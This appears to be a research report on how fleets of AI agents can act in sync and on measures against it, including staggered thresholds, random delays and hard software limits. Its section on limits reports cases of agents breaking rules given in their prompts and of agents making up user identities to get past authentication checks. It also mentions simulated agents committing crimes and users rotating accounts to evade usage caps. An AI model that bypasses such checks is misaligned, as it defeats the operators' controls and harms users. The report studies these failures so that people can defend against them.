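| Rule that every agent follows | Parameter dispersion | Execution over five days |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility target | −65% (±20) | −19% (±14) |
| Drawdown rule | −8% (±12) | −34% (±17) |

The calculation considers only the volatility that the agents themselves cause. In the full simulation, most volatility comes from outside events, which selling more slowly can't prevent. If the agents have different targets and memories, however, the same jump in volatility leads some to sell at once, some later and some not at all.

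The same drawdown rule already triggers at different points in a market fall when clients hold different portfolios. A client with 90% in stocks and the rest in cash loses 15% when the market falls by about 17%, whereas a client with 30% in stocks loses that much only when the market falls by half. Varying the 15% threshold adds little to this spread. It might help more in a fleet whose clients all bought the same portfolio on the same day, because their rules would otherwise all trigger together.

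Drawdown rules are dangerous because the agent sells half the client's stocks at once. Spreading out the sale gives the market time to absorb it, which keeps some other clients from reaching their own thresholds. In Kohli's simplified formula, this recovery makes the deepest point of a five-day sale only about 10% shallower. Most of the 34% must therefore have another cause, probably that slower selling keeps volatility down, which reduces the impact of each trade.

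The tail-loss measure also makes very slow execution look better than it is. A ten-day sale doesn't fit in a five-day window, so any one window misses part of the fall. The extra benefit of ten-day over five-day execution may therefore be overstated.

### When one provider's model fails

Model diversity helps when a fault affects only one provider. Kohli simulated such a fault by making one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days, as might happen if someone tampered with their data. When the faulty provider served 80% of agents, the market fell by as much as 105 basis points compared with an identical run without the fault. The fall was 67 basis points when the provider served 40% of agents and 19 when it served 10%.

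Using ten providers also creates more opportunities for a fault than using one or two. Diversity makes incidents smaller but not rarer, and an operator still has to notice each fault and move or stop the affected agents.

When the false information reached every provider, diversity did not reduce the fall, which was about 122 basis points with today's concentrated consumer market and 128 with ten equal providers. Staged execution, dispersion and the trading cap together reduced the 122-point fall to 64. These measures therefore protect better than provider diversity against a false news report that all the agents read.

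This experiment also limits the claim that shared opinions are fairly harmless. That claim holds when agents disagree with the market about which stocks to hold. If they all come to believe that stocks in general will fall, they sell the whole market, just as they would under a shared rule. Shared opinions may have looked more dangerous in the simulation by Ross and colleagues partly because it included only one asset, so agents had no other stock to switch to.

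### Replaying past crashes

Kohli also replayed the daily returns of the 20 stocks during seven real periods of market stress, adding agents that managed 10% of the market. The right-hand column shows the results with five-day execution, full parameter dispersion and the middle trading cap combined. Both columns of extra falls are in basis points.

| Period | Largest fall without agents | Extra fall with agents | Extra fall with agents and the three measures |
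|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | 253 (±61) | 67 (±75) |
| 2000–01 | 26.3% | 109 (±75) | −38 (±59) |
| 2008 | 67.8% | −148 (±26) | −111 (±26) |
| 2011 | 18.8% | 178 (±37) | 31 (±77) |
| 2018 | 23.2% | 88 (±149) | 6 (±48) |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 858 (±112) | 252 (±263) |
| 2022 | 17.8% | −15 (±100) | −15 (±18) |

The largest effect by far was in the Covid crash of 2020. The agents deepened a fall of about 40% by another 8.6 percentage points, and the three measures reduced this extra fall to 2.5 points. Each figure comes from only three runs, and the 2.5-point estimate is so imprecise that the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 5 points. Even the upper end of that range is below the lower end of the range for agents without the measures, so the improvement looks reliable.

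Slow declines were different. In 2008 the agents' selling pushed prices down by as much as 604 basis points along the way, but they sold early and began buying again before the market reached its lowest point, so the final fall was slightly smaller than without them. The danger in the model therefore comes mostly from sudden crashes, when volatility jumps and all the rules respond within days.

The replays use historical prices as if automated selling had not affected them. But by 2020, investors already had up to $2 trillion in strategies that manage volatility, and any selling by those strategies is included in the recorded fall. The 858 basis points are therefore best read as the effect of adding more such selling to a market that already had some.

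### A warning index built from totals

A supervisor can't see every agent's opinions and settings, so Kohli designed a fragility index that needs only the agents' combined trades, public prices and an estimate of price impact:

**fragility index = impact factor × market volatility × √(variability of agents' net trading) / (1 − loop gain)**

The top line estimates how far a typical burst of joint trading moves the market. The loop gain measures how strongly selling leads to more selling. At a loop gain of 0.5, a fall of 1% leads to sales that lower prices by another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, until the total reaches 2%. At 0.8, the same initial fall would grow to 5%.

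To test the index, Kohli generated 240 markets with widely varying settings and used the first two and a half years of each to forecast tail loss in the next two and a half. Kohli fitted the forecasting formula on 160 of the markets and tested it on the other 80. R² is the share of the variation between markets that a measure predicts, and it falls below zero when the forecasts are worse than guessing the average.

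| Measure | R² in the 80 test markets |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without the loop gain | 0.56 |
| Variability of agents' net trading | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Correlation between agents' opinions | 0.12 |
| Concentration of providers | −0.01 |

Provider concentration, the easiest of these measures to audit, was useless for forecasting market-wide selling. The loop gain added nothing either, because it stayed small in these markets. The index was typically off by 39 basis points, against a median tail loss of 87, so it can separate fragile markets from safer ones but can't forecast losses precisely. All the test markets came from one simulator, which uses the same square-root law that the index assumes, so the test can't show how well the index would work in a real market that follows a different law.

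An operator can calculate such an index for its own fleet from its order records. A supervisor would need totals from many competing firms, which are unlikely to hand over their clients' trades. Kohli proposes that each firm add up its clients' trades on its own computers. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation then combines the firms' totals so that the supervisor learns only the overall sum, and random noise hides each client's contribution.

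The same kind of sum can be used to calculate the effective number of independent agents without comparing agents in pairs. The method scores each agent's trades so that the scores average zero and have a variance of one, adds up all the agents' scores each day, and squares the sum. The effective number is the square of the number of agents divided by the average of the squared sums. For 1,000 agents with a typical daily sum of 318, that is 1,000,000 / 101,124, or 9.9, which matches the earlier formula's result for a correlation of 0.1.

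With ten million clients, a trading cap based on the noisy sum worked as well as one based on the exact sum. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days, and the cap reduced tail loss by only 24%, down from 41%. Smaller groups would need weaker privacy protection or a longer averaging period.

### How far the result carries

Kohli, an independent researcher working alone, used Claude to help build the simulation and write the paper. The code and raw results are public, so others can check them. The combined measures cut tail loss by 59% to 70% under each of 14 alternative assumptions about factors such as trading volume, price impact and the number of agents. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular setting, but all of those tests kept the same basic market design.

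That design leaves out investors who might soften a fall by buying cheaply when the agents sell, or deepen it by selling ahead of them. It also covers only large US stocks. Trades move prices more in less liquid markets, such as those for many bonds and smaller companies' shares.

The agents' 5% share of the market is also an assumption. In the US stock market, 5% would be trillions of dollars, whereas Robinhood's agent accounts held a little over $250 million in October. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of UK financial firms that month. In it, 46% of firms said they used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% said they used agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Kohli's figures therefore describe a possible future market. They also assume that every agent in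 the market adopts each measure, but an operator can change only its own fleet.

The largest doubt is whether language-model agents would behave like Kohli's formulas. They might for the risk rules, since a platform would probably run a volatility target as ordinary code whatever model gives the advice. Their opinions are harder to predict. In an ECB working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had two kinds of AI investor decide whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Investors that learned by trial and error withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language-model investors held more varied beliefs, which made them less coordinated and harder to predict.

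Other studies disagree about how readily language models herd. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, reports that similar prompts led to correlated behaviour in one simulated market, while experiments at the Federal Reserve found that the models herded less than people did. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) also cites a stress test in which shared prompts concentrated the agents' trades. If this holds more widely, varying prompts may be worthwhile for trading agents, even though rewording them did almost nothing to make models' factual errors less alike. None of the studies in the survey applied standard measures of market herding to live agents.

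The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is preparing an experiment with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank that could settle part of this question. According to *Project Logos* (2026), the partners will put language-model portfolio managers and rule-following ones into the same simulated market and compare how they invest. This would test the substitution that Kohli's results depend on. The aims listed on the BIS's project poster include finding out what makes agents act alike, how stress amplifies this and which interventions change their behaviour.

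The Bank of England told Parliament in April that its testing would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). In June its deputy governor for financial stability said the work could also examine whether agents' goals should include public policy objectives, and whether markets need a way to limit or stop faulty agents everywhere at once (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). BIS listed the project as ongoing that month, and Business Quarter still described it as in progress in late November. The partners do not appear to have published any results yet on which design choices cause herding.

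## What have random delays and staggered thresholds achieved in power grids?

Regulators have used staggered thresholds and random delays to stop devices from acting all at once. Germany reset solar installations that would otherwise have disconnected at the same grid frequency, which cut the capacity at risk to roughly the level European grid operators consider safe. Britain requires electric car chargers to wait a random time before they start, which turns a sudden jump in demand into a ramp, though the ramp is likely to become too steep as the number of cars grows. These measures are in use on physical equipment, unlike the parameter dispersion in Kohli's simulated market, but the evidence that they keep the grid stable still comes mostly from models.

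### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz. The frequency rises when generators produce more power than customers use, and falls when they produce less. German rules once required solar installations on the low-voltage network to disconnect as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was sensible for a single installation, because disconnecting it reduced the surplus. But by the early 2010s, according to the German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services*, the installations that would disconnect together were equivalent to about 9 to 13 large power plants. The European reserve could make up for a loss of at most 3 gigawatts (GW).

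Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018), in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, an evaluation for the ministry, simulated how a failure could unfold among the installations across continental Europe that still had risky settings:

1. A line exporting 2 GW fails. The grid now has 2 GW too much, and the frequency climbs to 50.2 hertz.
2. Installations producing nearly 6 GW disconnect, so the surplus becomes a shortage of about 4 GW.
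3. The frequency drops below 49.8 hertz, and other small generators start to disconnect because it is too low.
4. Twelve seconds after the first failure, the frequency passes 49.5 hertz, and the automatic disconnections now affect nearly 17 GW. Only cutting off whole areas of customers can save the grid.

The researchers chose an extreme case, with low demand and strong sunshine at the same time, which did not occur in their year of data.

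### What the retrofit required

The government responded in July 2012 with the System Stability Ordinance, published as the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012). For solar power, it mainly covered low-voltage installations above 10 kilowatts (kW) that had started up between September 2005 and the end of 2011. Network operators had to send a qualified electrician to adjust each inverter, the device that converts a panel's output into grid current. The required setting depended on what the inverter could do without being replaced:

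| What the inverter could do | Required setting |
|---|---|
| Meet the 2011 standard for new installations | Reduce output gradually as the frequency rises |
| Meet only an older guideline | Reduce output gradually, following the older curve |
| Only change its cut-off frequency | Disconnect at an assigned value between 50.25 and 51.00 hertz |
| None of these | No change |

Staggered thresholds were thus a fallback. Under the preferred option, every inverter reduces its output slightly and none has to disconnect. On the curve that Döring and colleagues modelled, output falls by 4 percentage points for each 0.1 Hz above 50.2 Hz. Many older inverters could not reduce their output this way. The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) by FNN, a German standards body for power networks, put the share that would need the fallback at about two thirds.

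The ordinance listed sixteen cut-off values. Inverters with coarse controls got a value between 50.30 and 51.00 hertz, in steps of 0.10, and those with finer controls got one between 50.25 and 50.95 hertz, in the same steps. Transmission operators had to spread the values evenly over the affected capacity in each control zone. An inverter could reconnect once the frequency was back at its own threshold, but only after at least 30 seconds, so that it would not keep switching on and off.

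FNN's figures imply that about 5 GW would need the fallback. With a single threshold, all 5 GW would disconnect together, whereas with sixteen equal groups, about 310 megawatts (MW) would disconnect at each threshold. If the grid has a surplus of 2 GW, disconnecting seven groups is enough to remove it, and the frequency stops rising before the other nine reach their thresholds. Staggering can therefore reduce the total capacity that disconnects, as well as spread the disconnections over time.

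That calculation assumes the frequency has time to respond after each group disconnects and before the next one does. The ordinance did not specify how quickly an inverter must disconnect after passing its threshold, so if the frequency rose quickly, several groups could disconnect before the first had any effect on it. Döring and colleagues still described the effect of the staggered cut-offs as unclear in 2018 and called for more research.

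### How long it took and what it cost

FNN expected the work to take about three years and cost €65–175 million for some 315,000 installations, or roughly €200 to €560 each. The estimate left out the management costs of network operators and manufacturers. Most inverters needed a site visit because remote access was common only on systems far larger than 100 kW. Network operators could recover half of their extra costs through network charges, so electricity customers paid much of the cost.

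The programme grew to cover about 500,000 installations with a capacity of 14.5 GW, and it ran late. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) blamed the delays on the number of parties involved, from installers to inverter manufacturers. The equipment was also hard to identify. According to *System Stability Regulation*, the transmission operators' page about the retrofit, they had to add alternative names to their list of inverters in 2013 because some devices displayed a different name from the one listed. Germany had another retrofit programme, mainly for wind, biomass and hydropower. Döring and colleagues put the time needed for each programme at six years or more.

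The solar retrofit was complete by the end of 2018. Low-voltage installations that could still disconnect too early fed in at most 2.65 to 3.35 GW, against a European target of 3.16 GW. The range is wide because nobody had reliable information about the settings of some installations, and Döring and colleagues recommended regular spot checks. The ordinance exempted inverters that would have needed replacing, so a solar industry statement in pv Europe's *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out* that all pre-2012 systems above 10 kW have been retrofitted is too strong.

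They also simulated the loss of a 2 GW export line in every hour of a year. The frequency passed 50.2 hertz in nearly 400 hours, but all of these were at night, when few of the risky installations were producing, and at most 650 MW disconnected. The remaining danger is therefore small, though this is due to the timing as well as the retrofit.

The ordinance set the same low-frequency cut-off for all the retrofitted solar inverters instead of staggering it. The cut-off was 47.5 hertz, at the very edge of the grid's permitted range. When the frequency is too low, the grid is short of power, and any generator that disconnects makes the shortage worse. Staggering suits an action that helps in moderation but does harm in excess. An action that only does harm, such as disconnecting at low frequency, is better delayed for as long as possible.

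### Britain's random delay for car chargers

Car chargers can synchronize because their owners respond to the same prices. In the Electric Nation trial, drivers who had chosen to delay charging caused a surge at 22:00 that was larger than the normal peak at the end of the rush hour. The surge did not overload the substation, but BEIS, the ministry then responsible for energy, cited it as a warning in its impact assessment for new charger rules (BEIS, 2021).

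Under the UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its power. It draws a new delay, to the nearest second, on each occasion. It must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, with a maximum that can be changed remotely, so a longer delay would not require new hardware. The delay does not apply when:

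- the owner or user overrides it;
- an equivalent random delay has already been applied, for example to a price signal;
- the charger is providing a fast balancing service to the grid.

The last exemption matters because a device that helps to stabilize the grid has to act at once. The energy supplier Centrica objected during the consultation that a ten-minute delay would disrupt cars providing this service. The rules cover private chargers at homes and workplaces but not public chargers or rapid ones of 50 kW and above. In its *Electric vehicle smart charging government response*, the government said smart meters already used random delays successfully. It chose ten minutes as the default because respondents worried about inconvenience to drivers, and accepted that it might have to lengthen the delay later.

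### What ten minutes achieves

Suppose 100,000 chargers of 7 kW are all set to start at midnight.

| | All at once | Spread over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chargers starting in the first second | 100,000 | 167 |
| Demand added in the first second | 700 MW | 1.2 MW |
| Demand added in the first minute | 700 MW | 70 MW |
| Total demand after ten minutes | 700 MW | 700 MW |

The chargers don't need to coordinate to achieve this. If each picks its delay at random, the number starting in any one second will typically be within about 13 of the average of 167. A driver waits five minutes on average, and one who has to leave before the battery is full loses only about 0.6 kilowatt-hours, or roughly two miles of driving.

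The last row of the table shows the limit of the measure. All the chargers still start, so the delay changes how fast demand rises but not how far. The time needed to keep the rise manageable grows with the number of devices:

**delay window = total demand / fastest rise the grid can handle**

Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a study for Britain's grid operator, describes a scenario for the 2030s in which 20 GW of chargers respond to the same cheap tariff. If their response were spread over ten minutes, demand would rise by 2 GW a minute. Much slower changes, of up to 275 MW a minute, had already pushed the grid's frequency slightly outside its operating limits when three undersea power links changed their flow together. To keep the rise to 275 MW a minute, the chargers' response would have to be spread over about 73 minutes, well beyond the 30 minutes that the regulations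 require chargers to support.

Sygensys also found that the charger's delay may not affect cars that control their own charging times, and that chargers may start immediately if they lose their connection. The regulations require chargers to come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks, defined as 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm, so many cars could start at 10 pm. A follow-up, National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* (2022), advised against writing fixed times into regulations. The network companies' Energy Networks Association, in *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?*, also expects to need something better as charging grows. These are engineering forecasts, not measurements of how the delay has worked in homes. BEIS planned a review by 2025.

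### Random waits before retries

Programmers use the same method when a server is overloaded. After a failed request, a program often waits one second before trying again, then two, then four. This exponential backoff doesn't by itself separate programs that failed together, because they all double their waits on the same schedule. The usual remedy, called jitter, is to have each program wait a random time between zero and the current backoff limit.

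Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, simulated 100 programs competing to update the same record (*Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, 2015). Adding jitter to exponential backoff cut the total number of calls by more than half.

### What carries over to AI agents

Random delays should work for AI agents wherever waiting does little harm, as when coding agents retry a failed request or a fleet starts its daily reports. They are also much easier to introduce than in the German retrofit, which needed electricians on site, because an operator can change its agents' settings remotely. The delay window still has to grow with the fleet, since the same window will let through ten times as many actions a minute with ten thousand agents as with a thousand.

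Trading is harder, partly because agents that sell push the price towards the next group's threshold, whereas solar installations that disconnect at 50.3 hertz move the frequency away from it. Staggered triggers can still help, as they did in Kohli's simulation, but a selling cascade doesn't stop itself as the inverters' reaction can. It is closer to the low-frequency case, in which German regulators moved the cut-off as far out as they could.

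Waiting can also cost a trader money. If a fleet's selling lowers a price steadily by 5% over ten minutes, an agent that sells $10,000 of shares at the end receives about $500 less than one that sells at the start. Customers who know this have a reason to set their triggers a little earlier or move to a broker with no delay. An override like the one on British chargers would make the problem worse, because many customers would use it at the same moment in a falling market. A broker would probably have to build the delay into its own order handling, allow no override, and draw a new random delay each time so that the same customers do not always sell last.

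European grid operators were similarly tempted to leave the cost to others, because a country that had not retrofitted its solar installations still benefited from its neighbours' work. They agreed that operators in countries that had not retrofitted would pay for extra reserves in proportion to the risk they caused. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, describes this as an added incentive to retrofit. Financial supervisors could in principle charge brokers for synchronized selling in the same way, but they would first have to measure how much each fleet contributes to it.

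## Do limits built into the software hold better than instructions to the agents?

Limits built into the software hold better than instructions. In one set of tests, agents broke rules in their prompts in 20% to 78% of runs. They broke none in any run when ordinary code checked the same rules before each action. But a limit controls only the quantity it is set on, and most limits apply to one agent at a time, so a fleet can stay within all of them while its agents buy or sell together.

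### What an operator can cap

A hard limit is a check between the model and the outside world. The model proposes an action, the check compares it with a number or a list, and an action that fails goes no further. Each kind of limit leaves a gap that another has to cover:

| Limit | Example | What it misses by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | Ten orders a minute | One enormous order |
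| Order size | $5,000 an order | A large trade split into small ones |
| Total exposure | $10,000 in any one stock | Rapid buying and selling below the cap |
| Spending | $50 a day in model fees | Cheap actions that do a lot of harm |
| Number of agents running | 1,000 agents | Each agent doing more |
| Permissions | May trade, may not withdraw money | Too much of a permitted action |

DX Terminal Pro, the memecoin fleet, had several limits built into its software. The maximum trade size could be from 5% to 100%, and the maximum slippage (the gap between the expected and actual price) from 0.1% to 50%, according to Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. At the top of those ranges, the caps hardly restricted anything. The permissions were stricter, because the software that placed orders could swap approved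 tokens but could not withdraw money, change the owner's settings or call any other contract.

Permissions matter most for coding agents, because a single change can do a lot of damage. GitHub's Agentic Workflows give agents read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions make any changes. This protection does not cover workflows with direct write access or custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

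### How a rate limiter works

A common design for a rate limit is the token bucket. The tokens are permissions to act and have nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Each order uses one token, new tokens arrive at a steady rate, and the bucket holds only so many. Suppose an agent's bucket holds 20 tokens and gains 10 a minute, or one every six seconds:

| Time | What happens | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
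| 0:00 | The agent sends 20 orders at once | 0 |
| 0:03 | It tries another, and the limiter rejects it | 0 |
| 0:06 | A token arrives, and the agent uses it | 0 |
| 1:00 | The agent has sent nothing since 0:06 | 9 |
| 2:06 | The bucket is full again | 20 |

If the bucket holds B tokens and gains r a minute, then

**most orders in t minutes = B + r × t**

This agent can send at most 30 orders in the first minute and 620 in an hour. The value of r sets the long-run pace, and B sets the largest burst. A simpler limiter counts orders and resets the count every minute, but an agent can then send its full allowance just before the reset and again just after it.

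### Why a limit on each agent does not limit the fleet

A fleet of N agents can send at most N times as much as one agent. A thousand of these buckets allow 20,000 orders at once and 10,000 a minute after that. Exposure adds up in the same way, so a cap of $10,000 per agent in any one stock lets a fleet of a thousand hold $10 million of it.

A second limit on the total solves this. A shared bucket that holds 200 tokens and gains 500 a minute lets through at most 700 orders in the first minute, however many agents are running. Kohli's simulated trading cap also acted on the agents' combined orders. The individual buckets are still needed, because a single faulty agent could empty the shared one and leave the others unable to act.

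DX Terminal Pro, where agents traded with real money, shows the problem. Each agent had a fairly tight limit of 12 to 15 actions an hour, but 3,454 active agents could together still make about 690 to 860 trades a minute. Barton and colleagues found that buying peaked at 441 trades in a single minute on 1 March, when 1,544 agents bought the same token within an hour.

A fleet-wide cap of 100 buys a minute would have cut that peak by more than three quarters. But it would still have allowed 6,000 buys over the hour, so the total could have grown just as large, as with the random delays for car chargers. Only a cap on the fleet's combined holding would have prevented that.

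The agents also sold together. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, which they defined as at least ten accounts selling the same token within ten minutes. That threshold is low because the fleet averaged about a hundred blockchain actions every ten minutes across at most twelve tokens. A busy spell would produce some cascades even if every agent decided independently. The largest cascade is more convincing evidence of herding because it had 438 sales, typically 9.5 seconds apart.

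The median account lost about half of its owner's money, and 16.2% of accounts finished in profit. Herding can't account for all of the losses, because every trade also cost 2.3% in fees.

### The same rule in a prompt and in code

The clearest comparison of instructions with hard limits comes from outside trading. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handled airline bookings, controlled functions in a car and managed medical records. Every agent had the full set of rules in its prompt. In half of the comparison, code also checked each action and, for example, refused to cancel a flight that had already departed.

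Without the checks, the share of runs that broke at least one checkable rule ranged from 20%, for GPT-5 on airline bookings, to 78%, when simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent. With the checks it was zero, because the code rejected every action that broke a rule. The checks did not make the agents less useful. The in-car assistant completed 72% of its tasks with the checks and 59% without them, and success rates in the other tests rose or stayed about the same, probably because the agent could see from the error message what was wrong and try something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that blocking a bad action can raise task success, by preventing a mistake that would have made the task unrecoverable.

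Newer models follow instructions better, but not perfectly. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 broke the policy in more than 98% of the episodes designed to provoke a violation when it had not seen the policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its prompt. Adding a sentence or a page of advice greatly reduced violations, but at these rates a fleet that met a thousand such situations would still break the rules about 130 to 150 times.

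Code can't check every rule. Hong and colleagues judged that simple or slightly more elaborate checks could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules. The rest concerned things like tone, fabricated information and whether a customer had really asked for compensation. Agents can also find ways round a check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that made up user identities to pass authentication, or took another unsafe route after being blocked. Some of the airline checks could be vulnerable to made-up identities, because the agent supplied the customer's ID. A trading platform should take the account number and balance from its own records.

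Blocking an action seems to work better than punishing the agent afterwards. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of Grok agents that could steal, assault each other and burn down buildings. Software blocked all 341 attempted crimes across 18 runs before they took effect. When the town imposed sanctions instead, the typical offender committed another crime within one simulated hour. One agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, was responsible for most of this. The researchers also designed the blocking software themselves.

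### What changed the trading agents' behaviour

DXAP, the successor fleet that traded mostly pretend money, provides another test. Between June and mid-August 2026, its agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader take a position larger than the money put up. At a leverage of 5, for example, $1,000 supports a $5,000 position, and a price move of roughly 20% against it wipes out the $1,000. The exchange usually liquidates the position a little before the loss reaches that point.

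Barton and colleagues examined 6,400 closed positions. Median leverage was 5 both in calm markets and in markets nearly six times as volatile, so the agents were not adjusting it to volatility. The liquidation rate rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest sixth to 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. The owner's configuration did predict leverage. Each step on a five-step risk setting added about 0.4 to leverage, and when an owner named a leverage in the strategy text, the agent usually stayed close to it.

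The researchers tried to make the agents more careful by requiring them to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but still chose positions of the same size as before. Those that stated the distance had a higher liquidation rate, 5.8% against 1.2%. The calculation may not have caused the difference, since agents may have done it more often in aggressive trades.

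A mechanical rule did much better. It attached two orders to each new position, one to close it after a 2% move against it and another to take the profit after a 4% move in its favor. The average result per position improved by 39 basis points (95% interval 21 to 57), or about $20 on a $5,000 position. Roughly 60% of the gain came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. The rule reduced losses but did not make the fleet profitable, and neither did any of the other 15 exit rules tested.

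That figure needs some caution because it compares outcomes for the same positions with and without the rule, so it must rest partly on recalculated trades. Most of the accounts were also simulated with no slippage, whereas a real stop order in a falling market often fills at a worse price than the stop level. The rule could also cause trouble in a large fleet. If 1,500 agents buy the same token within an hour and all attach a 2% stop, they again share a trigger that can make them sell together. Varying the stop levels would help, but the researchers did not test how much of the gain would remain.

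Positions that combined a momentum strategy with the highest trading frequency accounted for 62% of liquidations. Close to a fifth of them ended in liquidation, compared with none of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequencies. An operator could also refuse that combination, or cap its leverage, when the owner sets up the agent. But owners who choose it may differ in other ways, so removing the option might only move some of the risk elsewhere.

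The researchers built both fleets, and much of the raw data is private. But they do report that DXAP lost money and did worse than human retail traders on the same exchange, and they list three earlier findings they had to retract. Their simulated accounts liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would, so the liquidation figures are probably too low.

The evidence for hard limits over prompts is mixed, because many of the owners' settings were themselves instructions. In DX Terminal Pro, the software converted the settings into text for the model. They worked well on average. Moving the trade-size setting from lowest to highest raised the typical purchase from about 2% of the available money to about 95%. But the text did not always work as intended. In tests before the launch, the developers added percentages meant as gentle guidance on how often to wait. The agents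 treated them as targets, and those on the most active setting traded less than those on the middle one. In DXAP, an owner's strategy text often overrode the trading-frequency setting altogether. Instructions can change what agents usually do, but enforcing a maximum requires a hard limit.

### Spending caps that failed

A hard limit can still fail if the code behind it is wrong. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases, from 21 software projects, in which agents overran their budgets. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Endless retries were the most common cause in the wider collection. Khan searched specifically for failures, so the cases don't indicate how often overruns happen.

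Fleets are especially prone to one of these failures, in which several agents spend the same remaining budget. Suppose a job has spent $8 of its $10 budget when five agents check the balance at once. Each sees $2 left and spends it, bringing the total to $18. In Khan's test, agents sharing a budget this way overspent in all 30 runs. When the code checked the balance and reserved the money in a single step, so that no other agent could act in between, no run went over budget.

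Another approach is to divide the money in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, an agent that hands work to a helper also hands over part of its budget, so neither can spend the other's share. An early version had a bug that let agents transfer negative amounts, so an agent that gave a helper minus $5 raised its own budget by $5.

Relying on agents to track their own budgets is riskier than building limits into the software. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between an agent's capability and how well it judged its remaining budget. Training agents to manage their budgets helps, but *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which did so, still recommends a cutoff wherever the budget is strict.

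### How users get round platform limits

Platforms have strong reasons to cap agents. Agents opened 110 million pull requests, or proposed code changes, on GitHub in September 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. A traffic peak had already caused capacity failures and an outage that summer (Campbell, 2026, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*).

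Anthropic's paid plans have a five-hour limit and a weekly limit on use of Claude. All the agents that a customer runs in parallel draw on the same allowance (Dubey, *Claude Code Usage Limits*, 2026). Starting more agents does not raise these limits, so they constrain the fleet as a whole. But they apply per account, and customers can buy more accounts. Agentic.Schule's *Agentic Coding Around the Clock* (2026) gives instructions for switching automatically from one subscription to the next shortly before the weekly limit.

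An operator can face the same problem inside its own company if each team or agent has a separate login. Counting by owner solves most of the problem, and so does limiting how fast new accounts can be created. GitLab, another code-hosting platform, has a limit for each top-level group of 50 attempts an hour to create service accounts for certain AI workflows, but its *Non-configurable rate limits* lists the limit as off by default.

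Providers also relax their own limits. Woolf (2026), in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, counted six occasions in two weeks in July when OpenAI restored every customer's weekly allowance for its coding agent. These limits mainly protect server capacity, so resetting them is harmless when there is spare capacity. Resetting a limit meant to prevent damage would make less sense.

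### What limits cost

Tight limits block useful work and sometimes stop the wrong user. In *I blamed the agents for my rate limit*, a developer writing as PHP Boy Scout (2026) describes running more than twenty agent sessions through one GitLab account and repeatedly hitting its limit of 100 requests a minute. He suspected the agents and began to give them separate accounts, but they turned out to be idle. He had hit the limit himself by opening four of their proposed changes in quick succession to review them, and each page probably sent 25 to 35 requests. The program he used to investigate also consumed about 6% of the allowance.

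Limits on new contributors have a similar side effect. GitHub lets project maintainers cap pull requests, which *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026) presents as a way to manage the volume. *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an AI-generated article, argues that filtering by account age and posting pattern also catches newcomers to a project. It suggests rejecting changes for reasons anyone can check, such as code that fails to build.

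Spending limits also tie up money, because the software can be sure of staying within a budget only if it reserves enough for the most expensive answer a model might give. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. At five times, a $100 budget could support only 20 simultaneous $1 calls. A more exact estimate removed most of the excess but added about one to two seconds to every call. Neither method works reliably for models that charge for hidden reasoning.

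Queuing an action instead of rejecting it creates a delay. If 441 buy orders arrive in a minute and the limit is 100 a minute, the last one waits more than three minutes even if no others arrive. By then the price may have changed, and the agent may be about to make a new decision. Queued trading orders should therefore expire quickly.

The best level for a limit is hard to guess. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, chose the most generous output limits on its list and then had to raise them because they were cutting off successful work. An operator can avoid some of this by first running a new limit in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. Hong and colleagues used that method to count violations. If the limit would have blocked nothing even on the busiest days, it is probably too loose to matter in an emergency.

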